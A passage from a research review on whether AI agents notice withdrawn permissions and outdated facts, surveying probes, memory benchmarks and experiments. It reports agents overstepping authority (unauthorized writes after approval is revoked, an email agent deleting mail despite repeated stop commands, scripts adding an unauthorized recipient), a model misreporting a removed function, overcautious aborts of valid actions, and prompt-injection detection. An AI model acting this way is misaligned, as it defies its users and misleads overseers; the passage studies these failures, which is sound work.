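No one appears to have published a probe for whether an acting agent's permission is live, revoked or expired. Ding and colleagues surveyed work on persistent agents and found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority at all. Researchers who study revoked permissions, including Choi and colleagues and Santos-Grueiro, judge agents by their decisions and the effects of their actions. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), which studies requirements that a user cancels during a programming task, does the same. In one case, the model wrote a comment saying it had removed a cancelled function, then defined the function directly below.

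The closest work on instructions is about conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models incompatible demands, such as to answer in JSON (a structured data format) and in plain prose. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which demand the model would follow with 97 percent accuracy. Chance was 50 percent, but a classifier given only the type of conflict and the prompts' wording reached 80 percent.

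The direction that best separated the two outcomes did little to change them. Adding it to the activations raised the share of answers that followed the developer from 13 to only 16 percent, while adding an average of four other probe directions raised it to 53 percent. The labels also recorded which instruction the model followed, not which one had authority. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) labels its examples the same way. A probe trained like this on the release agent would predict whether the agent is about to publish, rather than whether it still has permission.

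*PRISM* (2026) comes closer to a general readout. It trains a second model to turn the first model's activations into a written list of the instructions and prohibitions in effect as the first model writes. Researchers could use such a tool to see whether a withdrawn approval disappears from the list.

The most closely related probe tested on agents as they carry out tasks detects instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email, web page or other tool result. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with between two billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled each step by whether the latest tool result contained such an instruction, not by whether the agent obeyed it. On new tasks and attacks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98.

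This probe only needs to detect something in the latest tool result, whereas a permission's status can depend on several messages far apart. The agents often obeyed the hidden instructions despite the signal in their activations. When Dong and colleagues had an outside program use the probe to decide when to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, the success rate of difficult attacks on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.6 percent to zero.

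## Do larger or better-trained models keep their information current?

Larger models generally do better on tests of updated information without special training, as we would expect if training at larger scale teaches models to keep track of changes. However, they improve much faster at recognising that something has changed than at acting on it. The evidence that scale helps has to come from models' behaviour, because their activations can contain the current value of a fact while their answers give the old one.

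### Full conversations and short notes

LongMemEval, a benchmark of long exchanges between users and an assistant, includes 78 questions about facts that changed between conversations. For example, one question is where Rachel moved to, and the current answer is the suburbs. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on these questions in two ways. In the first, the model received the relevant conversations in full, about two per question. In the second, it read them one at a time, rewrote its notes after each in at most 300 characters (about 50 words), and then answered from the notes alone.

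| Model | Full conversations | Own notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% | 19 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% | 27 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% | 15 points |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 mini answered 19 questions correctly only with the full conversations and four only with its notes. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were 13 and one.

Patel concludes that a bigger model does not fix the problem, and the gap was still there in the newest model, but better models did help. From GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1, accuracy rose by nine points with the full conversations and by only one with notes, which fits Patel's view. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 the pattern reversed, and accuracy rose by one point with the full conversations and by 13 with notes. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and these three differ in more than size, since GPT-5.4 is a later reasoning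 model.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from updates. The models had very little space and wrote their notes before they saw the question. Both errors that Patel quotes are omissions. In one, the agent was asked how many Korean restaurants the user had tried and replied that the user hadn't mentioned any. In the other, GPT-5.4 had no information about Rachel. An agent that had failed to replace an old value would have given a smaller number of restaurants or Rachel's previous home. The paper doesn't report a comparison with facts that never changed, which would show how much of the loss comes from updates.

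Patel works for Vrin, which builds memory for AI systems and would benefit if neither larger models nor larger notes were enough. But Patel has published the code, data and trained model, so others can repeat the tests.

Models have little trouble with simple updates when the conversation history is in their context. Frontier models scored 100 percent on artificial conversations that Patel wrote, in which users state each change plainly, such as a move from Chicago to Atlanta.

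### Changes that nobody states outright

People often reveal a change without announcing it, as the cyclist with a broken leg did in the earlier example. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, and their STALE benchmark contains 400 of them. In the simpler type, the two messages in a conflict concern the same fact. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the harder type, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg undermines the plan to cycle. Chao and colleagues hid each pair of messages in up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation.

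They then asked three kinds of question, each in a separate request. For the cyclist, the first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old fact is still true and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an open request for a commuting plan, with no mention of the bicycle or the injury. A Gemini model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgments 95.8 percent of the time.

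The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the plain models, which read the conversation history directly, without a separate memory system. The first figure in each pair is for the simpler type of conflict and the second is for the harder type.

| Model | Direct question | False assumption | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
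| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 9 | 1.5 / 0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |

In the Gemini, Qwen and GPT families, the larger model did better overall. The Qwen pair is the best evidence about size, because both models belong to the same release and their sizes are public. Tripling the number of parameters roughly doubled the score. But size clearly isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did far worse than the smallest Qwen model, even though the experimenters had removed some unrelated conversation to fit its context window.

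The gains also varied by type of request. On the simpler conflicts, the larger Qwen model gained 40 points on direct questions, 17.5 on open requests and 3 on requests with a false assumption. The gap between recognising a change and allowing for it in an open request therefore grew from 14.5 points to 37. A benchmark consisting only of direct questions would make scale look much more effective.

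Some of the failures are debatable. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be travelling, and a cautious assistant might reasonably ask. However, human experts reviewed every scenario, and cases like this can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92 percent on direct questions about the simpler conflicts but 30 percent when a request was worded as if the old fact were still true.

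The two Qwen models' attention patterns hint at what goes wrong. When the models answered open requests correctly, the question's tokens tended to put more attention on the new message relative to the old one, especially in the middle layers. The new message's tokens put little attention on the old one. Chao and colleagues caution that these are correlations, from at most 20 cases in each group. The patterns fit the earlier evidence that models work out what is current when a question arrives, and an open request gives them less guidance about what to look for.

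### An assumption that never appears in the answer

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, suggest why a model can recognise a change but fail to act on it. An answer to an open-ended request can depend on an outdated fact without mentioning it. For example, an assistant can suggest weekend activities around Seattle to someone who has moved to Austin without stating that the user lives in Seattle, so a model that rereads its draft for false statements may find none.

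In one test, models of different sizes looked for outdated assumptions in draft answers. They found between 44 and 100 percent of them when the question asked about the old fact or presupposed it, but only 6 to 38 percent when the request was open. The 38 percent came from GPT-5.5, so even a frontier model missed most of them. Adding worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt lowered the detection rate from 38 to 13 percent. The samples were small, but the result counts against the idea that more reasoning will reliably expose an outdated assumption.

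The release agent could fail in the same way. If someone asks it to "prepare everything for this afternoon's launch" without mentioning approval, its plan could include publishing and implicitly depend on Monday's approval.

### Have newer models caught up?

The plain models in STALE date from early 2026 or before, so we can't infer from the 55.2 percent score what current models can do. Later papers give only indirect evidence. Sun and He ran the whole benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, and reached 73.6 percent. But their system also checked and rewrote the model's drafts, and an earlier version of it scored 68.6 percent, so we can't tell from these figures how Sonnet 5 would do alone.

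*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the harder half of STALE into episodes in which an agent rejoins a team after an absence. In a baseline without the paper's filter for outdated memories, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 percent, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22.1 percent. We can't compare these scores directly with the original STALE scores because the task changed, but the wide spread between models again suggests that a model's training matters a great deal. No one appears to have published scores for newer plain models under STALE's original conditions.

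### Larger models and misleading dates

Larger models can also be more sensitive to a misleading clue. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on prompts containing two conflicting items. For example, an official calendar lists a meeting in Room B, while a stored note places it in Room A. With a plain note, the smallest model followed the note 19 percent of the time and the other three never did. When the researchers made the note look newer and more plausible, the models followed it 63, 72, 93 and 100 percent of the time, from smallest to largest.

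A further experiment varied the note's date separately from its label, source and position in the prompt. On average, a later date made the two smaller models 26 and 15 percentage points more likely to follow the note, and the two larger ones 52 and 56 points. A date one day later than the calendar entry was enough to produce this effect. The models may differ in training as well as size, and all four are small by current standards. In Llama models, the effect increased similarly between one and three billion parameters, but it was smaller at eight billion than at three billion.

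Whether this is a mistake depends on the situation. A later date is usually good evidence, and a person who saw a note written after the calendar entry might well believe the note. The larger models read the dates correctly and gave them more weight. But a message can be newer than the information in it, as when a colleague forwards the old checklist to the release agent.

Clear labels helped the larger models more. When Hu and Ramachandran marked the calendar entry as authoritative, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models became 42 and 33 points less likely to follow the note, while the two smaller models hardly changed. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect. Hu and Ramachandran also report that turning on the models' reasoning mode did not help, but they tested this only on prompts that contained the old value and not the current one.

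### Spending a limited number of checks

An agent with many stored beliefs can't look up the source of every one before it acts. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied which ones models choose to check. The agent plans marketing for a software company and inherits six one-line memories, each with a link to its source. One memory says that discounts raised sales but hurt renewals, and advises against using them again. A newer record withdraws that advice, and looking up the memory's source reveals the change. The agent can look up two sources. Three days later a competitor cuts its prices, which makes a discount tempting, and the agent has to decide what to do.

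In the first experiment, six models looked up the source of the warning in only 20 percent of runs, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing two sources at random. When the warning was out of date, they followed it 77 percent of the time. Nakayashiki then replaced one of their two choices with the relevant source, and decisions matching the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten more models from other organisations showed the same pattern.

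So the models could use the correction once they had it, but they rarely looked for it. They had little reason to, since nothing indicated that the advice had changed, none of the agents in these runs was planning a discount when it chose what to look up, and they got no more checks after the competitor's price cut. Checking the evidence behind one's current plan is sensible in those circumstances, and Nakayashiki doesn't claim that the choices were irrational.

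The problem shrank when the agents had more checks. With one, two, three and four checks, they looked up the warning's source in 5, 17, 42 and 89 percent of runs. Random choice would give 17, 33, 50 and 67 percent, so they beat chance only with four checks. In a version with three warnings, only one of them outdated, Nakayashiki added a sentence telling the agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options. With two checks, this raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made no clear difference.

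The success of that sentence suggests that the models had the ability but lacked the habit, which targeted training could plausibly teach. But the outdated warning happened to concern the tempting option, so a rule about limits directed the models to it. The same rule might not help them notice other kinds of outdated memory.

Model size made no consistent difference. Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 both missed the source in all 25 relevant runs of the first experiment, while Sonnet 5, which is between them in Anthropic's range, missed it in 24 percent. In a purchasing scenario, Opus missed the source in every run, while Haiku never missed it. Sonnet's rate rose to 64 percent in a later repeat of the marketing scenario, and Nakayashiki could not identify the reason.

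In all of these cases the outdated memory was a prohibition, so the mistake was too much caution. An outdated permission would lead to the opposite mistake. In the nearest case in the study, the memory left out the warning, which the source still contained. The agents checked that source much more often, in about two thirds of runs, but when the warning was still in force, they went ahead with the discount in 32 of 150 runs.

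### What improved in ChatGPT's memory?

The largest reported improvement is in a commercial product, ChatGPT. Its success rate on OpenAI's test of whether it updates outdated context rose from 9.4 percent in 2024 to 75.1 percent in 2026, as Patel notes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports a rate of 52.2 percent for 2025.

The test uses requests whose right answer changes as time passes. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), a user says they are in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation. After the trip, they ask for takeaway food, and ChatGPT should suggest restaurants near their home. The test covers only one way information goes out of date, and it doesn't check whether ChatGPT detects a withdrawn instruction.

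Most of the gain probably comes from the design of the memory system. Each year's score comes from a different system. In 2024, ChatGPT wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something, and these memories tended to go stale. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that goes through past conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT has stored. The 2026 version builds on that process and can change a note about a planned trip into one about a past trip once the dates have passed.

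Scale and training may have contributed too, because a language model presumably does the rewriting. OpenAI doesn't disclose in the announcement which models produced each year's score or whether it trained them for this task. It would have to run the old memory system with the new model, and the new system with the old model, to separate the causes.

A system can retrieve current information more often without any change to its model. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stored successive versions of real facts, such as which team an athlete plays for, and then searched for the current one. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of 468 questions, because old and new versions name the same subject and match the question about equally well. Picking the more recent of the top two results reduced that to 5 percent.

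Search results below the first one also affect accuracy. Murshed compared two ways of storing facts that always returned the same first result and differed only in whether outdated versions appeared further down. When the results had no dates, leaving out the outdated versions raised accuracy by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 points with another. A weak answer from an assistant with stored memories may therefore reflect the search results rather than the model's ability.

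### Separating size, length and training

Few experiments change one of these factors and hold the others fixed. The best available test of length is Patel's second, which used the same model and the same 25 questions but increased the history from about two conversations to about 48. With notes of 300 characters, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68 percent (17 correct answers) to 28 percent (seven). The added conversations were distractions that made no further changes to the fact in question. The test therefore shows that a longer history makes a fact harder to keep, but it didn't measure the effect of more frequent updates.

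Patel then raised the limit on the notes in proportion, to about 7,150 characters. Accuracy stayed at 28 percent, because four questions went from wrong to right and four went from right to wrong. With only 25 questions, this result is compatible with a true gain of 20 points. All 25 answers changed, which Patel takes as a sign that the model used the extra space, but a model can word its answers differently without having filled its notes. Patel also reports no score for GPT-4.1 mini with all 48 conversations in view, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from the difficulty of finding the fact.

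For targeted training, Patel defines a reward that depends on whether the agent gives the current value:

$$r = r_{\text{cur}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{stale}}.$$

$r_{\text{cur}}$ is 1 if the answer contains the current value and 0 if it doesn't, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if the answer asserts an old value and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the user moved from Chicago to Atlanta, "Atlanta" scores 1 and "Chicago" scores $-\lambda$. But in the training run that Patel reports, the reward was $r_{\text{cur}}$ alone. "Chicago" scored 0, the same as "I don't know", and "Chicago or Atlanta" would have scored 1, because the scoring program only checks whether the answer contains the right city.

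The run used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, and 2,000 artificial conversations in which the model had to rely on its notes. Its average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. By then, nearly every attempt succeeded, which left little to learn from. Patel then tested the model on the 78 real LongMemEval questions, which it had not seen in training. It answered 13 correctly, up from seven before training.

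The skill seems to have carried over from artificial conversations to real ones, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because it rests on one run and a difference of six questions. If the trained model got wrong even one of the seven questions it had answered correctly before, the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a standard paired test. The number of correct answers rose over the last two saved versions, from seven to ten and then 13, but each version builds on the one before, so these aren't independent confirmations. The test also included no facts that stayed the same, so the gain might reflect better note-taking in general.

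In Patel's paper, GPT-4.1 mini scored 57.7 percent without the targeted training, while the trained Qwen model scored 16.7 percent on the same 78 questions, with the same kind of notes and the same scoring program. These results make it hard to accept Patel's argument that training succeeded where a larger model did not. The two models differ in far more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. But whatever GPT-4.1 mini gained from its general training helped much more on this test than the targeted training did.

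The effect of size is clearest on STALE, where the larger of the two Qwen3.5 models did much better at recognising changes but only somewhat better at acting on them. Both models read very long histories, so the comparison can't show whether a larger model loses less as a conversation grows. Patel varied history length only with GPT-4.1 mini and tested targeted training only on a small model with short histories. None of these studies measured whether targeted training would still help a large model with a long history.

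## Do agents stop when their permission is withdrawn?

Strong models usually stop if someone tells them mid-task that their permission has been withdrawn. They are much less reliable at finding this out for themselves, even when they have a tool for checking. The best evidence on both points comes from Santos-Grueiro, who withdrew agents' permissions while they were working.

### Eighteen tasks with a change partway through

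In the main experiment, agents carried out 18 tasks on small services that the experimenter controlled. In each task, the agent had to read some records, prepare a change and then make it. Its instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval was still in force and the conditions under which the owner gave it still held.

Each task had two versions, with different events on the owner's side after the agent's first step towards the change. This made 36 cases. In 22, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the work that the agent belonged to. In the other 14, a fact that the approval depended on changed, for example when a record moved to a new version.

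Each case ran in three conditions. In the silent condition, the agent received no information about the event. In the notice condition, the result of its preparation step came with a factual statement of what had changed. In the status condition, the agent received no notice but could query a status tool at any time. A program that read only the services' own logs then determined whether each change was authorized when it took effect.

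The table shows in how many of the 36 runs each model completed the task through an unauthorized change. The last column counts the status-condition runs in which the model used the tool after the event.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
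| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's figures cover fewer runs because Anthropic's cyber misuse filter, which also blocks some harmless security work, stopped many of its runs. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and no runs of six others, so Fable's rates cover a different mix of tasks and we can't compare them directly with the other models' rates.

When nothing changed, GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 of their runs, Gemma completed 70, and Qwen, a much smaller model, completed 55. So if GPT, Sonnet or Gemma failed to finish after a change, lack of skill was rarely the reason.

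The experiment used only synthetic tasks and ran each one only once per condition. The results also can't isolate the effect of model size, because the models differ in too many other ways.

### Which silent failures could the agents have avoided?

In the silent condition, the agents had no way to discover a withdrawn approval or cancelled work, so they could have avoided these failures only by also refusing the task when the approval was valid. The 22 silent cases account for 17 of GPT's 25 unauthorized completions and 21 of Sonnet's 30. These completions don't show whether the models can represent a withdrawal.

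In the other 14 cases, the agents could have discovered the change by using their ordinary tools again before writing. GPT still made the unauthorized write in 8 of these cases, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11, Gemma in 13, and Fable in 6 of the 11 it answered. The instructions required the conditions to hold at the time of the write, so the agents had good reason to check again.

GPT and Sonnet had somewhat lower rates of unauthorized completions here than in the cases where they had no evidence to act on. GPT's rate was 57 percent, compared with 77 percent in those cases, and Sonnet's was 64 percent, compared with 95 percent. Gemma's was above 90 percent in both. With so few cases, these differences are only suggestive. But GPT finished three of the silent tasks with a valid authorization and Sonnet finished two, which they could hardly have done without picking up the new information.

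### What does obeying a notice show?

A notice that permission had been withdrawn nearly eliminated unauthorized changes by GPT, Sonnet and Fable. Qwen failed 15 times, but in 12 of those cases it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it, so those cases don't show whether it would have stopped after a notice.

Gemma's failures are more serious. Santos-Grueiro selected 32 pairs of Gemma's runs in which the model behaved identically up to the event and the notice arrived before any write. Gemma made the unauthorized change in all 32 runs without a notice and in 8 of the 32 runs with one, even though the notice plainly stated the problem.

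After a notice, the stronger models often found a permitted way to finish instead of just stopping. All 14 cases with a changed condition still had one, such as preparing the change again for the new version. GPT finished 11 of the 14 with a valid authorization, and Sonnet finished 8. An agent that stopped at any mention of a problem would have finished none.

Unless a test also includes valid actions, an overcautious model can appear to recognize invalid ones. In a separate experiment with 54 other tasks, the models saw a validation result and had to answer "commit" or "abort" with no chance to check further. GPT committed only 4 of the 215 actions whose result said that something was no longer valid. But it also aborted all 54 valid actions, on the grounds that they needed another check, so it would have scored zero on matched pairs. Sonnet and Gemma committed none of the invalid actions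 and 22 and 25 of the valid ones, respectively, so they did tell the two apart, though they were overcautious. Qwen committed almost everything. The "commit" option was called "safe_commit", and Santos-Grueiro notes that this name may have influenced the answers.

An agent that responds correctly to a notice may still have no lasting representation of the withdrawal. The third release agent, which acts on the most recent line about publishing, would pass the notice condition because the notice is the most recent such line. In the service tasks, the notice arrived with the result of the preparation step, shortly before the write, so the agents did not have to retain it through a long stretch of other work or record it in their notes. When Choi and colleagues required models to rely on notes, the models often failed.

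### Do agents check when nobody prompts them?

Agents could discover every withdrawal by querying the status tool. GPT queried it after the withdrawal in 34 of 36 runs and made no unauthorized change in 34. Sonnet queried it in 12 runs and made no unauthorized change in 12. These may not be the same runs, but the matching totals suggest that Sonnet's problem was failing to check. Sonnet never completed a task without authorization after receiving a notice, so it evidently understood what a lost approval meant.

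Having the tool did not help Qwen and barely helped Gemma. Fable used it in about half of its runs and still made an unauthorized change in two thirds of them.

GPT's habit of checking did not carry over to a longer task. Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix two historical bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library. They worked in OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, and had to edit the code, test it, commit it and publish it to production. The owner withdrew each agent's approval for production soon after the agent read it. The release instructions included a command for checking the approval's status. Under those instructions, an agent that lost its production approval was to publish instead to a staging server, for which it had a separate approval.

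This is close to the release agent's situation on Tuesday, with the difference that one command would have revealed the withdrawal. When the release service checked only that the code versions were consistent, GPT, Sonnet and Fable published to production in all 12 of their runs. All of the code passed its tests. In another 12 runs, the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication and refused. The agents then published to staging in 11 of them and stopped in one. In none of those 12 runs did an agent query the status before its first attempt to publish. When the withdrawal was visible from the start, the three models went to staging every time. (Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs tell us little.)

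We don't know why GPT checked so often in the service tasks and never in these four coding runs. It may have skipped the check in the coding tasks because it had already read a valid approval and then did a lot of editing and testing before publication. It may also matter that the status check was a command in the release instructions and not a tool in a short list. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only two bugs, but it does show that we can't treat checking as a fixed trait of a model.

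An agent's own actions can also invalidate an approval. In a test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, each model had approval for two changes to a support ticket at version 7. All five models requested both changes in one message. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied under the experiment's rules. LangChain made the second change anyway in all five cases. This example is debatable, since an owner who approves two changes at once probably wants both. But it shows that an agent may have to predict how its actions will affect its permissions.

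### Full marks for an unauthorized change

Standard benchmarks can reward agents for acting without permission. τ-bench tests agents that handle requests from simulated customers, and its official scorer compares the final state of a shop's database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order) and added a rule that the agent needs current permission for the account. The permission record was separate from the shop's database, so it did not affect the score.

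In one version, the owner withdrew permission immediately before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Sonnet and Fable each completed all three tasks without authorization, and Qwen completed one. The scorer gave full credit for all 13 completed tasks. The agents were not at fault, because they had no way to learn of the withdrawal.

In the other version, permission was withdrawn when the agent first checked its status, and the reply reported the withdrawal. Qwen never checked, but the other four models did, and all four correctly left the account alone. The official scorer counted none of these runs as a success.

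If developers trained agents on this score, an agent that ignored withdrawals of permission would get more reward than one that obeyed them, and an agent that never checked its status would get the most.

### An agent that would not wait

The best-known incident from actual use was in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting messages. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation, in which she writes "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent continues to run commands. She had to run to the computer that hosted it.

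Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". Ahmed (2026) reports in the Fortune article *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake".

Her explanation is plausible, but the public record doesn't confirm it. *Incident 1542* (2026), the AI Incident Database entry, attributes the explanation to her. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied that it did and that it had violated it. That reply doesn't confirm her explanation either, because her question restated the instruction, and a model can easily agree that it remembers something it has just read.

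The lost instruction was a restriction rather than a revocation, because Yue had never given the agent permission to delete anything. Her later messages were closer to a revocation, but it's unclear whether OpenClaw passed them to the model before the model issued its next commands. If OpenClaw did, the model ignored several explicit notices. Otherwise, the fault lay in the surrounding program, and a better model would have behaved the same way.

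### What gets lost in a summary

Researchers have since reproduced the loss that Yue described. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox to review, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the program replaced it with a summary, a step called compaction, and sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them.

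The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the instruction. The difference is large, although the sessions are not 100 independent trials, because they came from 20 random seeds, each continued with five different messages.

Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason that deletions still occurred is that a summary can also change the task. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional mail and spam, so the agent appeared to have a permission that no one had given it.

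In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted standing instructions into long conversations and checked whether different compaction methods kept them. On average, the methods kept 17 percent of the instructions. That average includes two simple methods that kept almost none, one of which retains only the last five turns. GPT-5.4 mini did better, but it kept anywhere from 6.7 to 98 percent, depending on the kind of conversation and the prompt. Shorter conversations lost fewer instructions.

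*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar effect with rules such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule that was fully visible. After compaction, they broke the rule in 30 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent when they had never been given it. Three judge models then checked whether 81 of the summaries still contained the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 cases where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40 percent of the 63 cases where the summary omitted it.

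The violation rate depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it acted on its own summaries, and in 53 percent when it acted on summaries by DeepSeek-V4. An agent may therefore seem to keep track of its permissions because its summarizer is good, and the same model may fail in a product with a different summarizer. However, Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and raising the limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28 to 7 percent.

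In both studies, the missing information was a restriction that was still in force, not a revocation. Losing a revocation could be more dangerous if the summary still includes the cancelled approval, because the agent then has no reason to doubt it. This is a concern because summaries of ongoing work tend to keep goals and drop restrictions, but neither study measured this risk.

Law Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an entry for October 2026 from OpenAI's index of misbehaviour by its own agents. According to the entry, an agent was reset in the middle of a task, then took up an unrelated email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to a message, but never ran them. Law Zava notes that a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

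### How often do agents exceed their authority?

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents went beyond what their users authorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, a result widely quoted as about one in five. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents. They tested four models, each with high and low reasoning effort, in three agent programs. In one task, for example, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account.

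Very little of this evidence concerns withdrawn permissions. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of situation that can lead an agent to overstep, but none is the withdrawal of a permission during a task. In the closest one, an instruction from an earlier conversation has expired but still seems to apply, although the agent could discover that circumstances have changed. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the 14 situations, so we can't tell how often agents acted on an expired instruction. The overall figure doesn't show how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks recreate situations in which they are likely to do so. The study also limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, so it couldn't test whether agents forget permissions over several days.

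Two of its other results are relevant to withdrawal. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more reasoning, from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2 to 19.6 percent.

Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6 percent of other runs. This is only a correlation, and asking helps only if it comes early enough. In 214 of the 313 runs where agents both overstepped and consulted the user, they asked only after their first unauthorized action.

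## What does an explicit state record add, and where does it fail?

An agent that forgets a withdrawal, or never looks for one, can still behave correctly if the system around it keeps track. Engineers have added this tracking at four points: when new information arrives, when the agent searches its memory, when it chooses between conflicting facts, and when its action takes effect. Each has produced clear gains in at least one test. But most of these systems still rely heavily on a language model, and some block actions that the owner wanted.

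### Revising memory when news arrives

Many memory systems store new information beside the old and leave the model to resolve any conflict when it answers a question. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, deals with conflicts as soon as new information arrives. It files memories in slots, such as where the user lives or how they commute. After each new conversation, a language model identifies possible changes and decides whether to keep each related memory, retire it, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. It also searches for related memories outside the slot that changed, because a broken leg, for example, affects commuting as well as health. When a user asks a question, the answering model receives only active memories as current facts. If the question assumes something that CUPMem has retired, the system blocks the assumption.

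The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly on STALE, the benchmark of unannounced changes, with different memory systems and with none. The first figure in each pair is for the simpler conflicts and the second is for the harder ones.

| Memory system | Direct question | False assumption | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
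| A-mem | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4 | 7.6 |
| mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Four of the five existing memory systems did no better overall than the plain model. For direct questions, LightMem, the best of them, had the new information among its top 20 search results 77.5 percent of the time, but the answer was wrong in 56 percent of those cases. These errors began when LightMem stored the new message. It found the matching old memory in 60.5 percent of cases but marked only 3.3 percent of those memories for an update, so both versions stayed in the store as if they were current.

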